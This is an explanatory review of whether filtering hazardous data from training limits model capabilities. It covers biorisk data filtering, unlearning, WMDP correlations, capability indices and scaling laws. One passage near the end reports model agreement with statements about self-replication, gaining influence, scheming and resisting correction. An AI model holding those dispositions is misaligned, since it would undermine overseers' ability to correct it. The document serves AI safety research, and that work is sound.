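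In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied a genome model whose developers had left certain viruses out of its training data. A little further training on some of those viruses also improved the model's predictions for a closely related species that the researchers had held back, and it soon predicted that species about as accurately as harmless sequences. For more distant relatives, predictions improved slightly in one test and not at all in another. The researchers could also predict the effects of mutations from the model's internal activations, about as accurately as with a model whose training data had included viruses. However, they had to fit their predictor to several thousand measured examples, which supplied part of the information.

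*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares protein models trained with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As in Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtering hurt performance on the removed material more in larger models and had very little effect on everything else. The paper also cites Roland and colleagues, who found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But more than three quarters of the damage to the largest model's predictions of viral sequences was in a single family of viruses, and further training on the removed proteins restored performance at every size with little compute.

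The filtered protein models also show roughly how much general improvement helps with a subject missing from a model's training data. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Scaling up the filtered models, which were trained without viral data, produced 36% of that gain (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) and 99% of the corresponding gain on non-viral proteins, so the rest of the viral gain depended on having viral data.

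The part that carried over probably reflects what viral proteins have in common with other proteins. Both follow the same chemistry, and filtering harmed predictions of protein stability less than predictions of how well a virus functions. Text on a hazardous subject may have either more or less in common with the rest of a training set than viral proteins have with other proteins, so the 36% figure can't simply be applied to language models.

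### Whether a capable model would infer the missing facts

In online discussions of the filtering experiments, some people have objected that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very intelligent. Someone who knows plenty of chemistry and biology should be able to work out much of what the filter removed. The remaining text also contains hints of the missing knowledge, in news reports, fiction and general science. And people first discovered all of these facts without a textbook that contained them.

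The last point is weaker than it looks, because people made many of the discoveries over decades in laboratories and workshops. The rest of the objection deserves a proper test, which the filtering experiments don't provide. On a completion-style question, researchers measure the model's probabilities before it has a chance to reason. A score near chance therefore shows that the model hasn't stored the fact, but doesn't rule out that a better reasoner could derive it if given time to work it out.

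Training only on text from before a certain date is a more drastic filter. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when digital computers did not yet exist. They showed it a few short programs in Python and asked it to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved some, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, they gave it a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

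Models of this type improve slowly at the task as they grow, but remain far behind models of the same design trained on web pages. Part of the gap comes from errors in scanning old books rather than from missing subjects. In a controlled comparison, text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of text transcribed by people. Later knowledge was also not fully excluded, since the model had some information about events of the 1940s. Still, it scored close to the web-trained model in language understanding and arithmetic, but very far behind it in programming.

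In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave models a better chance to reason. They took three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and trained each to stop recalling a particular classic algorithm, such as the standard way of finding the shortest route through a network. They then gave the model a programming problem that it could solve within the time limit only with an equally efficient method. The model could run code, read feedback on its failures and try again. The researchers tested 20 algorithms this way, with 128 attempts at each.

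Between them, the three models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, all from the 12 that a programming site rates as easier. They recovered none of the 6 it rates as harder. When the researchers described the missing method step by step in plain language, the two reasoning models solved all 20 at least once, so the failures weren't simply due to a loss of programming skill.

Feedback made the models succeed more often but did not help them recover more of the algorithms. With feedback, one model's average success rate rose from 20.5% to 30.1%, but the model recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms either way.

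The models may have kept traces of the algorithms they were supposed to forget, which would make reinvention look easier than it is. The forgetting also did some general damage. After one model was made to forget one of the nine algorithms, its score on a mathematics competition dropped from 82% to 46%, so some of its failures may reflect weaker reasoning, which would make reinvention look harder than it is. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a stricter test that would also remove the results that lead to the target, then use a proof checker or hidden tests to verify the model's derivation.

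Zhao and colleagues also tried a much milder intervention, which left the models' knowledge intact and only prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. This cut the success rate by an average of 23 percentage points across four reasoning models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. Apparently the name had helped the models recall a solution they already knew, so some of what looked like reasoning was memory.

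These models are much weaker than the best current ones. Mythos Preview discovered the attack on HAWK, but it had the published literature to work from. A fair test of the objection would require training a model of that strength without the relevant literature, which would be extremely expensive.

### Combining facts from separate documents

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and leave others that imply it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models can infer facts from such documents during training. For one of their five tasks, they trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities, each in a separate document. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 was better at these tasks than GPT-3.5. In some cases, models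 learned from training on the separate documents but failed when the same examples were in the prompt.

This is good evidence that deleting explicit statements may not be enough. But every document in the city task pointed to the same answer, and the model already knew a lot about Paris, so it only had to recognise the city. Hints about a hazardous fact would be scattered among billions of other documents and might point to something the model has never come across.

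*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies this ability as induction, finding a pattern common to many observations. Linking one fact to another is a different problem and seems to be harder for models. Researchers test it with two-hop questions, such as "In which country was the composer of this opera born?" The model may have learned who composed the opera from one document and where the composer was born from another. The question doesn't name the composer, so the model has to combine the two facts to answer it.

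Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, created artificial text to study two-hop questions. A standard model, trained as usual to predict every token, answered almost none of them if the linking item had never appeared in a two-hop example during training. They then designed a network that explicitly passes the linking item from one round of processing to the next. Two of its three versions were almost perfect when trained to predict only the answers. When trained on every token, the new network improved at first and then got worse, even though it could still recall both facts.

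Even putting the facts side by side may not help models combine them much. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. Each saw seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models answered correctly about half the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

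These failures matter less for models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can write down the composer's name, which leaves only an ordinary one-step question to answer. The two-hop studies show that pretraining alone doesn't reliably join facts together, so a model won't necessarily have learned everything that its training text implies. The right question has to come up in the prompt or in the model's own reasoning.

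Thinking of the question can be the hardest part of working out an answer. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson read medical articles on Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood supply to the fingers shuts down in the cold. They described patients' blood as unusually thick, with platelets that clumped together too easily. A separate set of articles reported that fish oil reduces both problems. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small clinical trial published in 1989 found that it helped some of them.

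Each step of Swanson's argument is easy to follow once someone has put the two sets of articles together. Finding the right pair is hard because ten thousand findings make about 50 million pairs, and nearly all of them lead nowhere. A language model trained on both sets of articles can check pairs far faster than a person, so it looks as if better models could soon do very well at this kind of inference. But Swanson's conclusion in 1986 was still a hypothesis. Many equally plausible ideas in medicine fail in trials, and reading more articles would not have shown whether his was correct.

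Rare facts may help a model infer new ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tested whether models could predict results in materials science and genomics from after their training data ended. The researchers varied the share of "monofacts", facts that appear only once in the training data, and found that models with a higher share correctly predicted more of the new results. This held for two model families and for both short and long reasoning. If the same is true of hazardous subjects, filtering out some facts would also make related facts harder to infer, because even a better reasoner would have fewer facts to work from.

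### The Nth Country Experiment

The Nth Country Experiment is the best-known test of whether skilled people can reconstruct secret knowledge. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began it in 1964 to find out whether a country without a weapons programme could design a nuclear bomb from public information. It recruited three young physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, had never worked on weapons and had no access to secret documents. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

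At first glance, this strongly supports the premise that general skill is the limiting factor. The physicists lacked the secret facts and the designers' know-how, but made up for both with open literature, training in physics and time.

However, the physicists had more help than that summary suggests. When they described an experiment they wanted to run, the laboratory's experts told them the likely result. A real newcomer would have had to build the equipment, carry out the tests and interpret messy data. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the first designers had not known for certain, and they didn't have to work out how to obtain the materials.

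The physicists also produced only a design on paper. Their result is therefore compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that making weapons depends on tacit knowledge, since much of that knowledge would be needed only after the design was finished. And their skill was not entirely general, because three equally bright historians with the same library would surely have taken much longer, if they had succeeded at all.

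### Inference, lookup and experiment

Whether skill can replace a missing fact depends on where the fact can come from.

| Kind of fact | Harmless example | How a model could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Can be inferred | The temperature at which water boils on a given mountain | Reasoning from textbook physics |
| Can be looked up | Which wire goes where in an old radio | Finding the manual |
| Only experiment reveals it | Whether a new alloy cracks after a year of use | Testing the alloy, or having someone test it |

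As models improve, the recovery chance r in the earlier formula should rise for facts that can be inferred, so filtering out those facts should gradually become less effective. If only experiment can reveal a fact, no model can find it by reasoning alone, although a better model may need fewer experiments.

Facts can move between these categories. Once someone tests the alloy and publishes the result, anyone can look it up. But if a developer removes the article from a model's training data and the model has no search tool, the result is as inaccessible to that model as it was before the test.

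A model can fail at a task because it lacks a single fact that is hard to infer or find. Suppose a task needs ten facts that a model lacks. The model has a 95% chance of inferring or finding each of the first nine, and a 5% chance of getting the tenth, which only an experiment reveals. Its chance of getting all ten is 0.95^9 × 0.05, or about 3%. A better reasoner that recovers each of the first nine 99% of the time has about a 5% chance. If someone gives the weaker reasoner the tenth fact, its chance rises to about 63%.

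For public facts, lookup may matter more than memory or inference. An agent with a search engine can find in seconds what a filter removed, much as O'Brien and colleagues' models could answer once they had the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could also use lookup to control access, by filtering sensitive biology out of a model's training data and keeping it in a separate database that only trusted users can connect to the model.

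They also point out that if a model can find a fact by searching, a person could find it without the model, so the model would offer limited uplift. That is right about the fact itself, but a novice may not know what to search for or which of twenty conflicting pages to believe, and a model that helps with those problems is contributing skill. The counterargument is therefore stronger where the facts are public, because deleting them from training does little to limit what an agent can find, and models differ mainly in how well they search and use the results.

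Know-how is probably harder to look up than facts. The reasoning models that Wu and colleagues tested gained from ready-made procedures but little from ordinary documents. A filter that deletes thousands of worked cases along with the facts might therefore still limit an agent with a search engine. Researchers could test this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and the same harmless troubleshooting problems in the deleted subject. If the filtered model did just as well, it would have been missing only the facts.

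## Whether scores on hazardous subjects follow general ability

A developer can separate hazardous knowledge from general ability by filtering the training text. Without filtering, most language models learn from much the same web pages, books and code, so the models that do best in general might also do best on hazardous subjects. To check this, researchers need a single number for general ability.

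### How to make a general-ability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made such a score for 26 chat models. They were concerned that developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, so they checked how closely various safety benchmarks follow general ability. They made the score in four steps:

1. Test every model on the same 12 benchmarks and put the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
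2. Standardise each column, so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than one with closely bunched scores.
3. Find the weights, one for each benchmark, that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) These weights define the first principal component.
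4. Use each model's weighted sum as its general-ability score.

If all 12 weights were equal, each would be 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, scored −7.56. The scores are comparable only among models in the same table.

The first component accounted for about 71% of the variance in the chat models' scores. This share depends mostly on how strongly the benchmarks correlate with each other. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, then

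share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The mean correlation between the 12 benchmarks was 0.675, for which the formula gives 70%. So the 71% mainly shows that a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, without showing why.

### The correlations with WMDP

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by general ability and by their scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. They also compared the WMDP ranking with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

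| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with compute | Variance left unexplained | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 | 23% | 0.48 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 | 34% | 0.59 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 | 26% | 0.51 |

The paper reports all of these correlations as negative percentages, such as −87.5%, because it scores every benchmark so that a higher number means a safer model. A model that knows more about weapons therefore gets a lower score.

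WMDP correlates with the general score about as closely as an ordinary benchmark does. When the first component accounts for 71% of the variance, the typical correlation between the score and a benchmark used to compute it is the square root of 0.71, or 0.84. The WMDP correlations are close to this even though WMDP was not used to compute the score.

This is good evidence that hazardous knowledge rose with general ability in the models of that time, but the sample was only 26 models, and they weren't independent. Eight were Qwen1.5 models of different sizes and five were Llama models, and models from one family tend to share much of their training data and methods. Treating all 26 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.94 for the biology correlation.

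### What a correlation of 0.875 leaves open

The last two columns of the table treat the rank correlations as ordinary correlations. For biology, the correlation with general ability is 0.875. Its square is 0.77, so general ability accounts for 77% of the variance in biology scores. The square root of the remaining 0.23 is 0.48, so an estimate of a model's biology score from its general score would typically be off by about half a standard deviation.

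If the models' biology scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, for example, the typical error would be about 7 points. Two models with the same general score would typically differ by about 10 points in biology.

This is accurate enough to tell a very weak model from a strong one. It is less useful for comparing the leading models, because they differ much less from one another than the models Ren and colleagues studied, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. If general ability were spread only a third as widely among the leading models, and the error stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.875 to about 0.52. The model with the higher general score in a random pair would then also have the higher biology score only about 67% of the time, compared with about 84% among Ren and colleagues' models.

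Epoch AI gives the same warning about correlations between benchmarks in general. Some benchmarks have scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Benchmarks with scores only for recent models can more easily rank those models differently.

Newer WMDP scores also differ between models of similar strength. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares a model built for programming with three open-weight models, and describes the programming model's WMDP results as on par with or below those of similarly capable models.

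| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

The two programming models scored lowest in both subjects. The top model beat the bottom one by 8 points in biology and 12 in chemistry, more than chance would easily explain. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if a model's score on a subject depends partly on how much text about it was in the training data. Three of the four biology scores are within about 3 points of each other, so WMDP biology may no longer separate stronger models well.

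### Newer measures of general ability

A principal component is easy to calculate only if every model has taken every test. That is rare, because developers stop using old benchmarks once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with a method from educational testing, where students who sat different exams need comparable marks. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that the index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

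expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

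Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also proposes using the method to detect sudden accelerations in progress.

The formula gives each model one capability, which makes sense only if benchmarks mostly measure the same thing. Several studies have tested this on recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single general factor and concluded that many benchmarks measure the same underlying ability. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also found one dominant factor, but Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the general factor had weakened. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability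 + Claudiness* looked for further components in the data behind the index.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance in the main component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% |

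These shares aren't directly comparable, because they depend on which tests the researchers included. Krakauer's five benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science questions. Epoch AI, whose share was the lowest, also included tests of vision, computer use and playing a factory-building game, and it had to estimate many missing scores.

The larger samples from 2026 still have one dominant factor. In Krakauer's data, the main component explained 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks for models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. A second component seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from broad recall, which would make a single score a worse guide to any one subject than before. But the 64% comes from just four models. Four models can have at most three components, so the largest would explain at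 least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

### What remains after the general factor

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on making its models good programming agents, and this did not automatically make them exceptional at mathematics.

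Zhu tested whether such leftovers help to predict a score. Zhu hid the scores on four benchmarks, one benchmark at a time, and predicted them from the other 11 using either a single general factor or three factors. The four benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. With the best-fitting methods, three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one, even though the four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, which would normally suggest that they measure nothing distinct. The improvement in squared error was about 4% of a benchmark's variance (95% confidence interval 2% to 6%), and Zhu found an advantage for the eight other benchmarks too. The advantage reversed with a different class of prediction methods, so it may not be robust.

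A benchmark of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP could look like a measure of general ability and still depend on a mix of knowledge and reasoning that a single score doesn't separate. Withholding WMDP scores and predicting them from separate knowledge and reasoning factors would test this better than one overall correlation.

Among hazardous subjects, cybersecurity has the best recent index. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. The general and cyber scores therefore share few tests. Epoch AI rescales the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so it can reveal a sudden jump in cyber skill but not whether cyber skill is improving faster than general ability over the years.

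In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated from about fifteen benchmarks that Claude Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber (90% confidence interval 3 to 13) and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5). By Anthropic's figure, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend in general ability, which is well inside the cyber interval. So its jump in cyber may have been no larger than its jump in general ability, even though the cyber jump got most of the attention.

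An early version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5 in cyber, so further work on the same model raised its cyber score a lot. The early version has no general score, so the index can't show whether general ability rose as much.

A single index is least reliable for specialised models. Epoch AI warns that such a model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. A low general score is therefore weak evidence that a model trained heavily on biology or hacking lacks dangerous skills in that field.

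### Why hazardous and general scores might rise together

The WMDP correlations are evidence that general ability is informative about hazardous knowledge. They are much weaker evidence that reasoning is the limiting factor, because the general score also measures things other than reasoning.

Ren and colleagues' general score combines 12 benchmarks, some of which test knowledge. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including virology and computer security. WMDP scores could therefore correlate with the general score partly because WMDP and these benchmarks contain similar questions.

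This overlap alone probably can't explain much of the correlation. If all 12 benchmarks correlated equally with one another, and WMDP and MMLU measured exactly the same thing apart from general ability, the overlap would raise WMDP's correlation with the general score by only about 0.03, since MMLU is one of 12 tests. The more serious problem is that the first component reflects whatever differs most between models, which could be knowledge, reasoning or both.

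A larger training run usually raises both general ability and scores on hazardous subjects. In Ren and colleagues' data, biology scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, followed compute slightly more closely than they followed general ability. The correlation between compute and general ability was 0.965 for base models, which have not had chat training, and similarly strong for chat models. If we use 0.965 for the chat models, the estimated correlation between general ability and WMDP scores among models with the same compute is about zero for biology (−0.04) and chemistry (0.07), and 0.24 for cybersecurity.

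These estimates are very rough because they combine figures from different sets of models. Lowering the 0.965 to 0.93 would raise the biology estimate to 0.18. But the estimates show that we can't tell from the data whether a model that reasons better than others of its size also knows more hazardous biology. The correlations could be high simply because bigger training runs improve everything.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu's account of this work, removing the effect of size lowered the mean correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tests, but much of it remains. In newer models, whose size is often secret, Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Later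 releases have better data and training methods as well as more compute, so this doesn't identify a cause either.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on many tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them at the same time because customers want them all.

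The difference matters a lot for hazardous subjects, because commercial developers have little reason to improve a model's knowledge of weapons. If the link to general ability were purely contingent, this knowledge should lag behind. WMDP scores kept pace with general ability, which is some evidence for the deep view. The evidence is modest because customers do want models that are good at ordinary biology, chemistry and computer security, and because WMDP leaves out the most sensitive material.

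Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which may also make their scores correlate without any shared mechanism of reasoning. A study of such models can't show what would happen if the data differed. The clearest exception is O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered data, which lost biology knowledge but kept their general scores.

A single extreme exception hardly changes the overall correlation. Suppose we added one filtered model to Ren and colleagues' 26, and it ranked in the middle for general ability and last for biology. The correlation would fall only from 0.875 to about 0.83, but an estimate of that model's biology score from its general score would be much too high.

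### Whether gaps between subjects close with scale

A correlation compares the order of models at one time. It doesn't show whether a subject improves faster or more slowly than others as compute grows. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured this directly. They started from the usual assumption that error falls as a power of compute:

E(F) = α × F^(−β)

F is training compute, E is the error, α sets its initial level, and β is the rate of improvement. Dividing the error on a subject of interest by the error on a baseline subject gives the ratio law:

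G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

G is the ratio of the two errors, γ is the ratio of their α values, and Δβ is the baseline's β minus the subject's β. If Δβ is negative, the subject improves faster than the baseline, so G falls as compute grows and a subject that started behind catches up. If Δβ is positive, the subject improves more slowly and falls further behind. If Δβ is zero, G stays constant.

Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, using 10^18 to 10^20 operations of compute. For academic subjects, they used MMLU, with science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the baseline. On one of the collections, as compute increased from the bottom to the top of this range, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on STEM questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. The ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, or about 11% for each tenfold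 increase in compute, which corresponds to a Δβ of about −0.05.

Gaps between subjects narrowed on all three collections, although the collections favoured different subjects. On the collection with the most academic and legal text, humanities started 29% behind STEM and ended within 5% of it. On another, humanities went from 21% to 12% behind STEM.

We shouldn't extrapolate the fitted curve very far. Under the fitted law, the ratio in the worked example would reach 1 with only about twice as much compute, and humanities would then move further and further ahead of STEM. The largest training runs now use more than a million times the compute of the largest models in the study.

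By contrast, Held and colleagues found that loss fell at different rates for different regional varieties of English, though it fell for all of them. They compared loss on written texts from several countries with loss on American English. With each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English gained 0.3% to 0.5% on American English, and Singaporean English roughly kept pace. Nigerian English fell behind by a further 0.3% to 0.8%, and Sri Lankan English by 0.5% to 0.9%.

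Models tended to improve faster with size on English from countries that had more English speakers online when the texts were collected, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties. This suggests that models improve more slowly on kinds of text they have seen less of. Increasing model size changed the gaps between varieties, but training a small model of fixed size on more text left them almost unchanged.

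### Which case hazardous subjects resemble

WMDP consists of exam questions about established science and computing, so it looks much more like MMLU than like a regional variety of English. If its scores change with scale as they do on the academic subjects, larger scale should narrow any gap between hazardous knowledge and other knowledge.

However, the academic gaps may have narrowed partly because of how the researchers measured loss. The prompt listed the possible answers, and the loss covered the full text of the correct one. A small model might do badly because it hasn't yet learned to repeat one of the listed answers, and learning this would lower its loss in every subject. Models couldn't lower their loss this way on the regional texts, where they had to predict ordinary writing.

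Practical knowledge of why experiments fail may resemble the regional varieties of English, because little of it is published. If so, models would improve on it more slowly than on textbook biology, and a test like WMDP would not show the difference. The comparison is loose, because Nigerian and American English differ in local names and expressions, while an unusual laboratory failure may follow from chemistry a model has already learned.

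A subject can also fall further behind the average while still improving. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, ten times the compute cuts average loss by about 11%. If a hazardous subject fell behind at the fastest rate measured for Sri Lankan English, the same increase in compute would still cut its loss by about 10%. Held and colleagues caution that small differences in loss can mean large differences in what a large model can do, so even this slight lag might matter.

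Their results on "AI risk" don't settle whether dangerous skills keep pace with general ability. The questions test whether a model agrees with statements about things like improving itself, gaining influence or resisting correction. Agreement with self-improvement, influence and self-replication rose with compute, while agreement with scheming and resisting correction stayed flat or fell. A model can agree that it would copy itself to another computer without knowing how, or disagree despite being able to.

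## Whether average loss follows general reasoning

Benchmarks of general ability mix knowledge with reasoning, so they can't settle whether average loss tracks general skill. A more direct test is to train models to the same loss in different ways and see whether they reason equally well. If they do, forecasters can predict reasoning from loss alone. Otherwise, they also need to know how the developer reached that loss.

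### Models with the same loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They used more than 30 models, which had from 300 million to 32 billion parameters and were trained on 33 billion to 3 trillion tokens. All the models used the same collection of English and Chinese text, the same architecture and the same tokeniser, which is the program that cuts text into tokens. The researchers then gave the models 12 sets of questions on general knowledge, reading, everyday inference, exam subjects and mathematics word problems.

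At a given loss, model size made almost no difference to scores on either recall or reasoning. A small model that had trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 for trivia questions and −0.975 for the English word problems (negative because lower loss is better). The correlations are this high partly because they come from successive stages of three training runs, in which nearly everything improves. The single curve shared by models of different sizes is stronger evidence of a link between loss and score.

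On four of the 12 sets (two broad exams, and the word problems in both languages), models did no better than guessing until their loss dropped to about 2.2 nats, and then their scores climbed. To check whether right-or-wrong scoring had caused this threshold on the exams, Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct choice instead, and the threshold remained.

A forecaster who had seen only models with losses above 2.2 nats would have had no sign that scores would rise, even though loss was falling the whole time. Forecasting gets easier once loss falls below that threshold. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, lowering loss from 2.2 to 2.0 nats takes nearly seven times as much compute, so a developer who increases compute in smaller steps would see the scores rise along the way.

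### Loss and reinforcement learning in chess

None of this shows whether pretraining loss still matters after post-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied that question in chess, where a program can check every move. They first trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. They then trained the models on written-out lines of possible play, and finally used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move was correct.

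Before any post-training, the researchers compared ways of splitting each of 11 compute budgets between a larger model and more games. The split that gave the lowest loss on unseen games was also close to the best for solving puzzles.

Pretraining loss was still a good guide to puzzle scores after reinforcement learning. Among models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, the strength of the rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 at the smallest amount and 0.99 at the largest amount, which was 10,000 times greater. Loss was a less reliable guide to scores measured just before reinforcement learning than to scores measured after a lot of it. So post-training doesn't necessarily disrupt the ranking that pretraining sets. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained mostly on mathematical text.

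These results are weaker evidence about average loss than they seem. The chess models' pretraining data was all chess, and 70% of the language model's main training mix was mathematics, so both losses were close to domain losses. Predicting what chess players will do requires knowing a lot about good moves. Predicting ordinary web pages is much less closely related to a skill like diagnosing a failed experiment.

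Loss was not sufficient even in chess. Shen and colleagues' formula for the score after reinforcement learning is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Here L is pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and it depends more on the number of tokens than on the number of parameters. A small model trained on a lot of text can have the same loss as a large model trained on less text, but by this formula the small model would probably gain faster from further reinforcement learning.

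### Different best sizes for knowledge and code

The balance between model size and the amount of training text also affects which skills a language model learns. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, the best model size for factual questions at a fixed amount of compute was larger than the best size for code. The size that minimises average loss tends to lie between the two.

This means that average loss can stay almost the same while a developer trades knowledge for reasoning, or the reverse. Any smooth curve is almost flat near its lowest point, so changing the size slightly from the one with the lowest average loss has little effect on the average. But that size is not the best one for either facts or code, so the same change lowers loss on one and raises it on the other.

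Suppose the best model size for facts is four times the best size for code, and the average weights the two equally. Suppose also that each loss is 0.01 nats above its minimum when the model is half or twice the best size, and that this excess grows with the square of the number of doublings from the best size. Average loss is then lowest at twice the best size for code. Making the model about 40% larger than that raises average loss by only 0.0025 nats, but it raises loss on code by 0.0125 nats, five times as much, while loss on facts falls.

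The choice of training text can matter more than a moderate increase in compute. At the smallest compute budget, Roberts and colleagues lowered loss on code more by adding code to the training mix than by moving to the next budget with the original mix. The best model size for a given skill also changed by almost 50% between mixes.

### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary "dense" language model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. With 64 experts and two used per token, the model can store far more than a dense model that does the same amount of computation. Its total parameters roughly determine how much it can store, and its active parameters, the ones used for a given token, determine how much computation it does on that token.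 Many leading models now use this design, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) compared mixture-of-experts and dense models on a task of pure recall and a task of pure reasoning. In the recall task, models memorised an invented phone book, and a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the reasoning task, models had to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points, and adding experts helped little.

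The researchers then trained both kinds of model on about 65 billion tokens of real text and compared those with equal perplexity, which means equal average loss because perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. The mixture-of-experts models did better on questions about world knowledge, but the two designs did about the same on everyday inference and mathematics. In this experiment, models with equal loss were therefore similar in reasoning but not in recall, as the premise requires.

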